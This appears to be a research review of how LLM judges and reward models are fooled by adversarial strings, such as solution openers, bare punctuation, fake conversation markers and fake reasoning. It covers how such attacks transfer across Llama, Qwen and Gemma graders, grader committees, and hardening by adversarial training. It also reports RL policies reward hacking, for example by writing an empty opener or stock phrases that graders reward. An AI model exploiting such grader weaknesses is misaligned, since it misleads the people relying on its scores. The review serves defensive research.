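The strongest attack on all four judges was a combination of fixed-text attacks. It succeeded 95% of the time when a judge scored one translation and 51% of the time when a judge compared a bad translation with a reference. The 95% figure reflects a low bar, since it counts any rise in the score after an allowance for changes in quality. Fake reasoning was the second strongest of the attacks that needed no search. Attacks optimized using another model's internals, or by searching its vocabulary, transferred poorly and on average lowered the score on all four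 judges, after the same allowance. However, the searches had fixed budgets, and longer ones might have done better.

The results for typed decision models fit this pattern, as does the loss of effect when Maloyan and Namiot transferred their search-based attack. But the explanation is still an inference, because none of these studies varied only the breadth of the weakness. Their attacks also differ in strength, length and how closely they were fitted to one judge. Some attacks don't fit neatly into either group, including the ordinary-looking strings in *AdvJudge-Zero* and the solution openers that Zhao and colleagues trained their judge to reject.

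Optimization alone can't prevent an attack from transferring, because Alazraki and colleagues found theirs with reinforcement learning and it worked on three unseen judges. Transfer seems to depend more on what an attack exploits than on how it was found. Their policy could influence the judge only through another model's ordinary answers, which may have pushed the policy toward exploiting a broad preference. Adv-RM pushed its policy the other way by rewarding disagreement.

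A policy in ordinary training is under neither pressure. It is trained to raise one grader's score, and it might exploit a weakness that other graders share or one specific to that grader, whichever is easier to find. Rerunning Adv-RM's search with λ set to zero, then testing the resulting responses on other reward models, would give a better estimate of how often such a policy's exploits transfer.

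### Differences that don't come from the backbone

Two graders can have different weaknesses even when they share a backbone. The clearest evidence is a controlled experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, who trained two reward models from Llama-3.1-8B with the same recipe and preference data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the training examples. The attack policy still learned to write responses that raised the score from one model, the target, while lowering the other's. On 128 test prompts, every selected attack beat the target's average score for ordinary responses, but a much larger reward model, used as a substitute for human judgment, placed each one among roughly the worst 5%.

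If the order of the data can create different weaknesses, finding different weaknesses in a Gemma and a Llama reward model doesn't show that the backbone caused them. A proper comparison would first measure how well attacks transfer between two graders built on the same backbone, then check whether they transfer less well between graders built on different backbones.

The training goal also matters. Tiwari and colleagues, whose work on process reward models appeared in the first section, compared graders from Skywork and Qwen. Rewording a correct solution barely changed either grader's score. Adding a false assumption lowered the Qwen grader's score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Skywork grader's by only 0.15. Removing the question had a larger effect on the Skywork grader, 0.20 compared with 0.07 for Qwen.

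Policies trained on the two graders also exploited them in different ways. With a small Skywork grader, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning, and about 43% of its reward gain disappeared when the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. With the Qwen grader, the policy ended up writing a single opening sentence and no mathematics.

The scoring rules help explain this. Skywork's grader estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen's grader looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step. A solution that makes no mathematical claims contains no errors, so an empty answer is a natural way to cheat the Qwen grader.

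The size of the grader also mattered. Tiwari and colleagues optimized 100-token strings to raise the scores of faulty solutions, then tested the strings on eight new faulty solutions. The average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter grader, but only from 0.32 to 0.38 on its 7-billion-parameter grader. On the Qwen grader, it fell from 0.29 to 0.25. They did not test one grader's strings on another, or vary the backbone while keeping the training goal fixed. Their results show that graders can fail in different ways, but not that the backbone is responsible.

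For judges, the prompt can matter as much as the model. Li, Xu and colleagues gave four judges the same translation task with three widely used prompts. One attack used a false signal that the evaluation was already complete. It made the Llama judge fail to choose the reference translation 7% of the time with the first prompt, 0% with the second and 73% with the third. The Mistral judge's rates were 38%, 96% and 49%. Llama therefore looks far safer than Mistral with the second prompt but more vulnerable with the third. If a team changed both its backbone and its prompt, it couldn't tell which had caused a change in robustness.

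A better prompt can also help several backbones at once. Li, Xu and colleagues tuned a prompt on one judge, OpenChat, using one attack and Chinese-to-English translations. Across three attacks and six translation directions, the Mistral judge's average failure rate was 17.5% with the tuned prompt, compared with 40% to 62% with the three standard prompts. The Qwen judge's rate fell from between 10% and 15% to 3.6%. OpenChat's rate with the tuned prompt was 6.1%, lower than with one standard prompt but higher than with the other two (2.1% and 3.1%).

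## What does a grader inherit from its backbone?

A grader inherits preferences from its backbone, and training on human preferences doesn't always remove them. Researchers have shown this most clearly for values, such as whether a reward model scores "freedom" above "love". The evidence that graders also inherit exploitable errors is less direct and comes mostly from studies of committees of graders.

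### Value differences between Llama and Gemma reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* follows earlier work by some of the same researchers, which used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

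In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference was general, using ten leading reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. As answers, they used 263 words from a psychological dictionary that distinguishes agency from communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

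When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If two bell-shaped distributions differ by that much, a random value from the higher one is higher than a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the Llama models weren't just scoring agency words higher on every question.

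The Llama models favor agency words only relative to the Gemma models. When the team scored all the tokens that the two vocabularies share, the Gemma models' top ten answers contained an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten averaged 2.33 agency words, but still had more communion words (3.67).

A second dictionary, with 2,040 words about morality, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect how the models score those words in any context.

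### The same gap in the backbones

If these biases come from the backbone, they should be there before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the original pretrained models showed these differences.

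They also compared the backbones across the whole shared vocabulary, by treating one language model as if it were the other after reward training. Reinforcement learning usually raises a policy's reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting model. Let p₁(y | x) be the starting model's probability of answering y to prompt x, let r(x, y) be the reward, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances the two goals is

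p₂(y | x) = p₁(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The second formula works even if nobody trained p₂ from p₁. For any two language models that give every answer a nonzero probability, it defines an implicit reward: the one that would have turned the first model into the second.

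Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and "Love" 60%, while Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and "Love" 15%. If β is 1 and we ignore the constant, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is log 8, or about 2.1, for "Freedom" and log 0.25, or about −1.4, for "Love". But a junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a reward of 6.9, even though both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then scores 0.47, "Love" scores −0.52 and the junk token scores almost zero.

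With the real models and this weighting, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons used only one question, but they suggest a larger backbone from the same family wouldn't remove the bias.

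### How much of the bias preference training removes

The ten public reward models differed in training data and methods as well as backbones. To isolate the backbone's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score the full vocabulary.

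On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stayed stable for more than 5,000 further training steps. As the gap narrowed, each model moved toward the other. The Gemma model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for words like "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. The gap between Llama and Gemma closed only with about 100,000 pairs or more. In a smaller follow-up, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow on the Skywork data, and 106,000 pairs from the other dataset didn't close it.

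A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method adds a term that preserves the backbone's ability to write text and may also preserve its biases, but Christian and colleagues did not test the term separately. They also tracked the bias with only one question and one-word answers, so 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. Still, the experiment shows that the same recipe can produce graders with different values on different backbones.

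Malik and colleagues found another inherited trait using RewardBench 2. Each reward model ranked text from its own backbone or a related model slightly higher than other reward models did. This remained true when they separated the reward models by training data. A policy from the same family as its grader might therefore receive slightly higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

Later training can also override what a model inherits. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared the preferences of several chat models over 15 outcomes. Two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, share the same base weights and differ only in later training. The correlation between their preferences was 0.05, while Llama's correlation with DeepSeek, which shares none of its weights, was 0.60. This is only one pair of models, and they are chat models rather than graders, but it shows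 that a shared backbone doesn't guarantee shared preferences.

### From a value bias to an exploitable weakness

An exploitable weakness makes the grader give a bad answer a high score. A value bias doesn't do this. "Freedom" and "love" are both reasonable answers to the question, so a policy that learns to write more about freedom isn't cheating. Christian and colleagues did not test whether their reward models inherited exploitable weaknesses.

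Few preference pairs are likely to concern the greatest thing in the world, so training may leave much of the backbone's original ranking in place. Preference data probably also contain few examples of gibberish or of solution openers with no solution after them, so a grader's score for such text could depend heavily on its backbone too. The second claim is an inference from the first, and some weaknesses may come from the preference data instead. If people usually chose the longer answer, for instance, reward models on every backbone could learn to overrate length.

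A direct test would repeat the controlled experiment with attacks in place of dictionary words. It would need several training runs per backbone, because changing only the order of the training data can give two reward models different weaknesses, as the previous section described.

### Committees as a test of inheritance

If graders inherit errors from their backbones, a committee of graders should work better when its members have different backbones, because more of their errors should cancel out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested a mild version of this idea with T5, an early Google language model. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each backbone into a reward model five times, again with different seeds,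 giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more in which of many new answers they scored highest. In summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. The other models generally scored a winner lower than the model that picked it did. Models from a different pretraining run scored it much lower than models from the same run did, so models with the same backbone shared some of the overestimate. This is better evidence of inherited errors than the value biases are, because it concerns answers that a grader overrates.

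Committees of five reward models also did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The team used the largest reward models to choose among sampled summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The figure rose to 87.3% for committees whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for those whose members came from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the committees' errors. But PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated the committees' choices above those of single reward models.

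The policy still learned to exploit errors that the committee's members shared. In the dialogue task, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All these changes occurred both in training against the full committee and in training against its individual members.

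### What averaging can remove

A simple formula explains both the benefit and its limit. Suppose each of n graders makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two graders have correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to c × s², divided by n²:

(n × s² + n(n − 1) × c × s²) / n² = s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

With five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average error is s²(0.6 + 0.4/5), or 68% of one grader's error variance. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 28%. Adding graders reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

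| Error correlation | Variance left, 5 graders | Variance left, 20 graders | Variance left, unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% |

Five graders with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore better than any number with a correlation of 0.4.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favor answers that the committee overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derived a limit on the resulting overestimate. Call v the share of variance left after averaging. If extreme errors are rare enough, and we set aside any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most

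s × √(2 × v × ln K)

With one grader and 16 answers, the limit is about 2.4 × s. A committee of five graders reaches the same limit at 59 answers if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and at about 20,000 if the correlation is 0.1. A committee with highly correlated errors allows only slightly more search at the same risk. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling does.

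In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for policies trained optimally on the average of n reward models. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the policy approaches the one a perfect reward model would produce as n grows, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one the biased average would produce. The theorem assumes that the reward models come from the same random process, such as repeated runs of one recipe. Using several model families changes that process and may reduce the shared bias, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

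The committee's scores also can't reveal a shared error. If five graders all give 8 points to an answer that deserves 4, their scores look the same as if it deserved 8. Afrin and Shihab proved that identifying such errors requires outside information or further assumptions. Disagreement between graders shows only the errors they don't share, so Adv-RM can miss a response that every grader overrates.

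### How correlated are judges from different families?

The benefit of a mixed committee depends on c, the correlation between its judges' errors. Recent measurements suggest that c is often high even between judges from different developers. In these studies, a correlation of 1 means that two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict the other's.

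In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. The variance formula implies that nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine judges as a committee were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the committee.

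Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, with an average correlation of 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Ambiguous questions may explain part of the correlation, because Kohli used datasets on which people often disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

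Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check product labels for online shops. The error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, although the committee still beat every individual judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hundreds of models, also found more shared errors between models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing a committee's members with better ones could make their errors more alike.

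Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem with accurate judges. They tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Among the study's six strong judges, the average error correlation between judges from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models.

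| Judges | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations, product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Six strong judges, preference pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of only 0.21. The effect of family was inconsistent. On RewardBench, the correlation was 0.08 lower between judges made from the same model than between judges made from different models, but on another dataset it was 0.19 higher.

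The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between strong and weak judges. Adding five open judges to the six strong ones made the committee equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger committee was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the committee of three strong judges. A weak judge's errors can be independent of a strong judge's simply because the weak judge makes many mistakes that the strong one doesn't. The variance formula doesn't account for this loss of accuracy because it uses the same error size for every grader.

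Graders can also make the same errors for reasons other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, the commercial decision model from the previous section. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading, scoring conventions missing from the instructions, and disagreement among the people who set the correct answers. The study could not separate these causes, so high correlations between families are not evidence that the backbones are alike.

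A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in one dataset so that a group of judges with a known bias toward one answer position would often be wrong together. Altering 20% of the answers lowered the correlation between votes from 0.22 to 0.07. The ten judges then appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. Anyone judging the committee by average correlation alone would have rated it higher after the change.

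### Can a mixed committee make up for an untested grader?

The correlations above come from ordinary answers, not answers optimized to fool a committee. In a more relevant test, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a reward based on how likely a committee of graders was to answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The four graders came from different families: the Qwen model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo.

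Using a committee of graders with four different backbones did not prevent reward hacking. Accuracy improved at first, but as training continued, the committee's reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, much as it had with a single grader. The policy had learned stock phrases and reasoning patterns that most of the graders rewarded even when the answer was wrong. The graders were small and had no special hardening, so a stronger committee might have lasted longer.

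Adding a few known answers was more effective. In a separate run where the Qwen model graded itself, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the grader's prompt for 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy declined only slightly. They did not combine this method with the committee.

Suppose a team adds a grader with an untested backbone to four tested graders and averages all five scores. If some text exploits a weakness that only the new grader has, raising its score by 5 points, the average rises by 1. If all five graders share the weakness equally, the average rises by the full 5 points. Even a 1-point rise could be worth exploiting if the policy has no easier way to raise its score. Using the median would further limit a single grader's influence, although Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the median and the mean.

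A mixed committee can therefore reduce the harm from an untested grader's own weaknesses, but it can't show whether the grader has them or whether the other members share them. The team needs answers of known quality to find that out. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such examples to estimate which errors their judges shared. The examples would also need to include the kinds of answers a policy produces under optimization, because graders that make different mistakes on ordinary answers may still make the same mistakes on those.

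## Does training a judge against one family's attacks protect it against another's?

Sometimes it does. In the main experiment on this question, one training recipe made a Qwen judge almost immune to attacks found on other model families, but gave a Llama-based judge no protection on average. A more balanced mix of training examples cut the Llama-based judge's failures by two thirds, though the reason is less clear.

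### Near-empty answers

Zhao and colleagues' Qwen judge had rewarded solution openers during training, so they checked whether other judges made the same mistake. They replaced each entire answer with one of ten short strings. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic solution openers in four languages. Each judge also saw the correct answer, so it should always have rejected all ten.

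| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any string and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (Llama 3 8B, trained to grade mathematics) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR (Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
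| Master-RM 7B (Qwen2.5 7B, hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Judges from every family tested had this weakness, but to very different degrees. Llama 3 8B accepted these answers six times as often as Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size. Family doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 72B was closer to the Llama judges than to Qwen2.5 7B.

Zhao and colleagues hardened a judge, Master-RM, by adding 20,000 opening sentences to its training data. The data contained none of the ten attack strings, yet Master-RM rejected nearly all of them, even bare punctuation. But most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training, along with a different prompt. Qwen2.5-RLVR, which has the same backbone and learned from the same 160,000 graded answers without the added examples, had already reduced the rate of accepted attacks from 12.6% to 1.1%.

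Zhao and colleagues hardened only Qwen models, so their results don't show whether the training method works on Llama. They also found that a defense requiring no training can transfer badly. When they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 85.6% to 42.5% for Llama 3 8B but rose from 22.1% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5 7B.

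### A larger set of attacks

Li and colleagues looked for more attacks on six general-purpose judges: three Qwen, two Llama and one Gemma. They started with no known attacks and used three sets of mathematics problems (AIME, MATH and GSM8K) and one set covering many subjects.

When the strings replaced the whole answer, only two of the 24 pairings of judge and dataset had a false-positive rate below 90%: Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K (69%) and Qwen2.5 7B on the multi-subject set (79%). The ten strings from Zhao and colleagues produced average false-positive rates between 54% and 72% on three of the datasets, and 97% on GSM8K.

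The new sets did better mainly because they were larger, since a set counts as successful if any one of its strings works. With Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the full set of 936 strings had a success rate of 99.9%. The ten strings that had worked most often during the search reached only 61.5%, less than the 68.0% for the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues.

Adding a string to the end of a wrong solution was much less effective. At least one string worked on 58% of problems with Omni-Judge, 28% with Llama 3.2 3B, 23% with Qwen3-30B, and 8% or less with the other Qwen and Gemma judges. Li and colleagues conclude that Llama-based judges are more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but the division is less clear than that. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on only 200 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate (22% to 34%) includes Qwen3-30B's 23%.

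When the new strings replaced the whole answer, they fooled Master-RM on 2.3% to 9.6% of problems, depending on the dataset. They fooled Qwen2.5-RLVR, which was trained without the 20,000 added examples, on 2.3% to 10.8%. The added examples had stopped nearly all the known tricks but gave almost no extra protection against the new ones.

The two papers report different results for some judges. Li and colleagues tried the ten older strings on Omni-Judge and reported false-positive rates below 0.4% on every dataset, while Zhao and colleagues reported averages between 4% and 23%. The gap is wider for General-Verifier, another judge trained to check answers. Zhao and colleagues found that one opener fooled it on 87% of AIME problems, while Li and colleagues reported 0% for all ten strings combined. Both judges normally write some text before their verdict, so the difference may come from how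 each team ran them and extracted the verdict. A low rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Training on one family and testing on others

Li and colleagues then trained three judges to resist attacks: Omni-Judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR and Qwen3-30B. For each judge, they built 10,000 training examples, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The wrong half consisted of ordinary wrong answers, attack strings alone, and attack strings inside a plausible sentence.

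The team trained Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, only on strings found on the two Llama judges, then tested it on strings found on Qwen and Gemma judges. They trained the other two judges on strings found on Qwen judges and tested them on strings found on Llama and Gemma judges. Unlike Adv-RM, this method didn't require a search on the judge being hardened.

The simple recipe picked attack strings at random from the training pool. The balanced recipe first sorted the strings into classes and used each class equally often.

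| Judge | Training | Own family's attacks | Other families' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| | Simple | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | None | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| | Simple | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| | Balanced | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| | Simple | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Testing only attacks from each judge's own family would suggest that the simple recipe had worked on all three judges, but attacks from outside the family show that it hadn't worked on Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues reran one recipe on several judges, so their experiment tests both how broad each defense is and whether the recipe transfers from one judge to another.

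All the hardened judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. But this test was easy, because the correct answers had the same short format as those in the training data.

The average for Omni-Judge hides large differences between datasets:

| Training | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 34.0% |
| Simple | 2.3% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
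| Balanced | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 17.0% |

The simple recipe helped against outside attacks on MATH and GSM8K, but more than doubled the failure rate on the multi-subject questions. So the protection transferred in part, and the average result depends on which datasets the team included.

The judges' vulnerabilities before hardening may partly explain why the two larger failures turned out so differently. Qwen3-30B was about equally vulnerable to attacks from its own family and from others. Omni-Judge was much more vulnerable to Llama attacks than to others, even though its Llama set was smaller (265 strings, versus 572 from the other families). If most attacks on Qwen3-30B exploited one broad weakness, training on any family's strings could fix it. The attacks on Omni-Judge seem to have exploited several narrower weaknesses.

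The filtering experiment from the first section fits this explanation. After strings containing special markers or telltale words were removed, outside attacks almost never fooled Omni-Judge but still nearly always fooled Qwen3-30B. One ordinary conversational word made Qwen3-30B accept 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

A text filter might therefore have protected Omni-Judge better than the simple recipe did. But Li and colleagues filtered the list of attacks, not the judge's input, and honest solutions often contain words such as "answer". When they tried a practical filter on Qwen3-30B that stripped special markers and tidied the spacing, the rate went from 96% to 97%.

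### An unbalanced set of attacks

Li and colleagues attribute Omni-Judge's failure to the mix of attacks in its training pool. They sorted the 265 Llama strings into nine classes. Two related classes, which imitate the hidden markers that separate speakers in a conversation, made up 44% of the pool, compared with less than 30% in the pools for the Qwen judges. Another 130 of the Llama strings were short pieces of ordinary text, which left only 18 for the other six classes.

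One of those six classes imitates the heading that introduces the correct answer in the judge's prompt. Strings of this kind, found on Qwen judges, caused 99% of the hardened Omni-Judge's failures on the multi-subject questions. Li and colleagues say the Llama pool contains no such strings, although they count two in their own tally.

This class has only two of the 265 attack strings, so it has little influence on training if strings are picked at random. It would supply only about 13 of the about 1,670 training examples that consisted of an attack string alone. The balanced recipe picks a class first and then a string within it, so each class supplies about 185. With that change, the failure rate on the multi-subject questions fell from 71.7% to 17.0%.

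The comparison is good because both recipes used the same 265 strings, judge and training settings. The improvement was also large on the dataset where the neglected class had done the most damage. Balancing made almost no difference on the two Qwen judges, where the simple recipe already worked.

Other results fit the explanation less well. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on only the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues, outside attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time, less than half the rate with the simple recipe. Li and colleagues say these strings cover six of the nine classes, but under their published sorting rule, all ten appear to belong to the class of ordinary short text. If so, a judge can gain much of the protection without seeing most of the classes in training.

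The choice of classes also matters. The team tried two automatic groupings, one by which problems each string worked on and the other by similar wording. When they balanced the training data across those groups, outside attacks fooled Omni-Judge 97% and 99.6% of the time, more than three times the rate before any hardening. Attacks from its own family still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Hardening can therefore make a judge far more vulnerable to outside attacks even when it gets near-perfect results on familiar ones.

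A person defined the successful classes by reading about 100 of the strings and writing rules to sort them. A Claude model and a Gemini model, given short definitions of the nine classes, sorted the strings almost the same way. This shows that the classes are easy to recognize, but not that a new model family's attacks would fall into the same nine.

### How many attacks to train on

Li and colleagues varied how many different attack strings they used to harden Omni-Judge. They kept the training set at 10,000 examples, so each string was repeated more often when there were fewer of them.

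| Strings used in training | Other families' attacks accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, from five classes | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread across classes | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, spread across classes | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 that worked most often in the search | 98.2% | 100% |
| All 265, balanced | 10.0% | 100% |

Training on five strings made the judge safer, partly by making it reject about one right answer in six. Ten strings gave the best result, but only when the team chose them for variety. Training on the ten most effective strings left the judge almost completely open to outside attacks, which is good evidence that strong attacks don't necessarily make a good training set.

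The result for 50 strings is harder to explain, because class imbalance alone can't account for it. Li and colleagues point out that 41 of the 50 came from only two classes, because the rare classes had run out of strings. But the full pool was just as unbalanced, with 230 of 265 strings (87%) in two classes, and the simple recipe on that pool led to a failure rate of 32.3%, compared with 99.9% for the 50 strings.

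Chance may partly explain the result. Each row comes from a single training run, and Bukharin and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data can give two graders different weaknesses. Several runs with 50 strings would show whether the failure is typical. Until then, the table doesn't justify a general rule that ten strings are better than 50.

The team repeated the first four rows on Qwen2.5-RLVR, where outside attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time before hardening. After hardening, they succeeded between 0.5% and 1.0% of the time at every size. The team takes this as evidence that the collapse at 50 strings came from the Llama pool and not from the method, but Qwen3-30B, which started at 98.3%, would have been a more demanding test.

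### New attacks on the hardened judges

A second search, on one Qwen judge and one Llama judge, found 3,954 strings that the first had missed. They fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on 10.3% of problems, compared with 0.4% in the original test. They fooled Omni-Judge on 31.0% of problems with the simple recipe and 12.3% with the balanced one.

The balanced recipe therefore kept its advantage, but the gap between Qwen3-30B and the better version of Omni-Judge almost disappeared. Part of the increase for Qwen3-30B probably comes from the larger set. Li and colleagues tested only hardened judges on these strings, so the results don't show how much the hardening protected against them.

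They also searched for attacks on the hardened judges directly. None of 807 attempts worked on Qwen3-30B and none of 50 worked on Omni-Judge. The Omni-Judge result means little because 50 attempts are few and this kind of search barely worked on that judge even before hardening. Of the 526 strings it found, most were plausible answers to the problems and only 35 were real attacks, each of which worked on just one problem.

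### Is the backbone responsible?

These results don't show that Llama judges are harder to protect than Qwen judges. Omni-Judge is the only Llama-based judge the team hardened, and it also differs from Qwen3-30B in size, later training, prompt and the words it uses for a verdict. The two judges were also tested on different outside attacks, because each test left out attacks from the judge's own family.

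Changing the training pool while keeping the judge fixed would give a clearer answer. The team could harden Qwen3-30B on a set of Qwen attacks with almost none from one class. If balance is what matters, Qwen3-30B should then fail against outside attacks from that class. If it still resists them, Omni-Judge's failure probably has more to do with the judge than with the balance of its training pool.

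### Hardening during reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also tested whether hardening prevents reward hacking. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, using verdicts from Qwen3-30B as the reward. They ran the training ten times with the ordinary judge and ten times with the judge hardened by the simple recipe, first on MATH and then on GSM8K. The policy wrote 8,000 answers in each run, and the team counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong ones.

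| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers approved, average | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Wrong answers approved, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Policy accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

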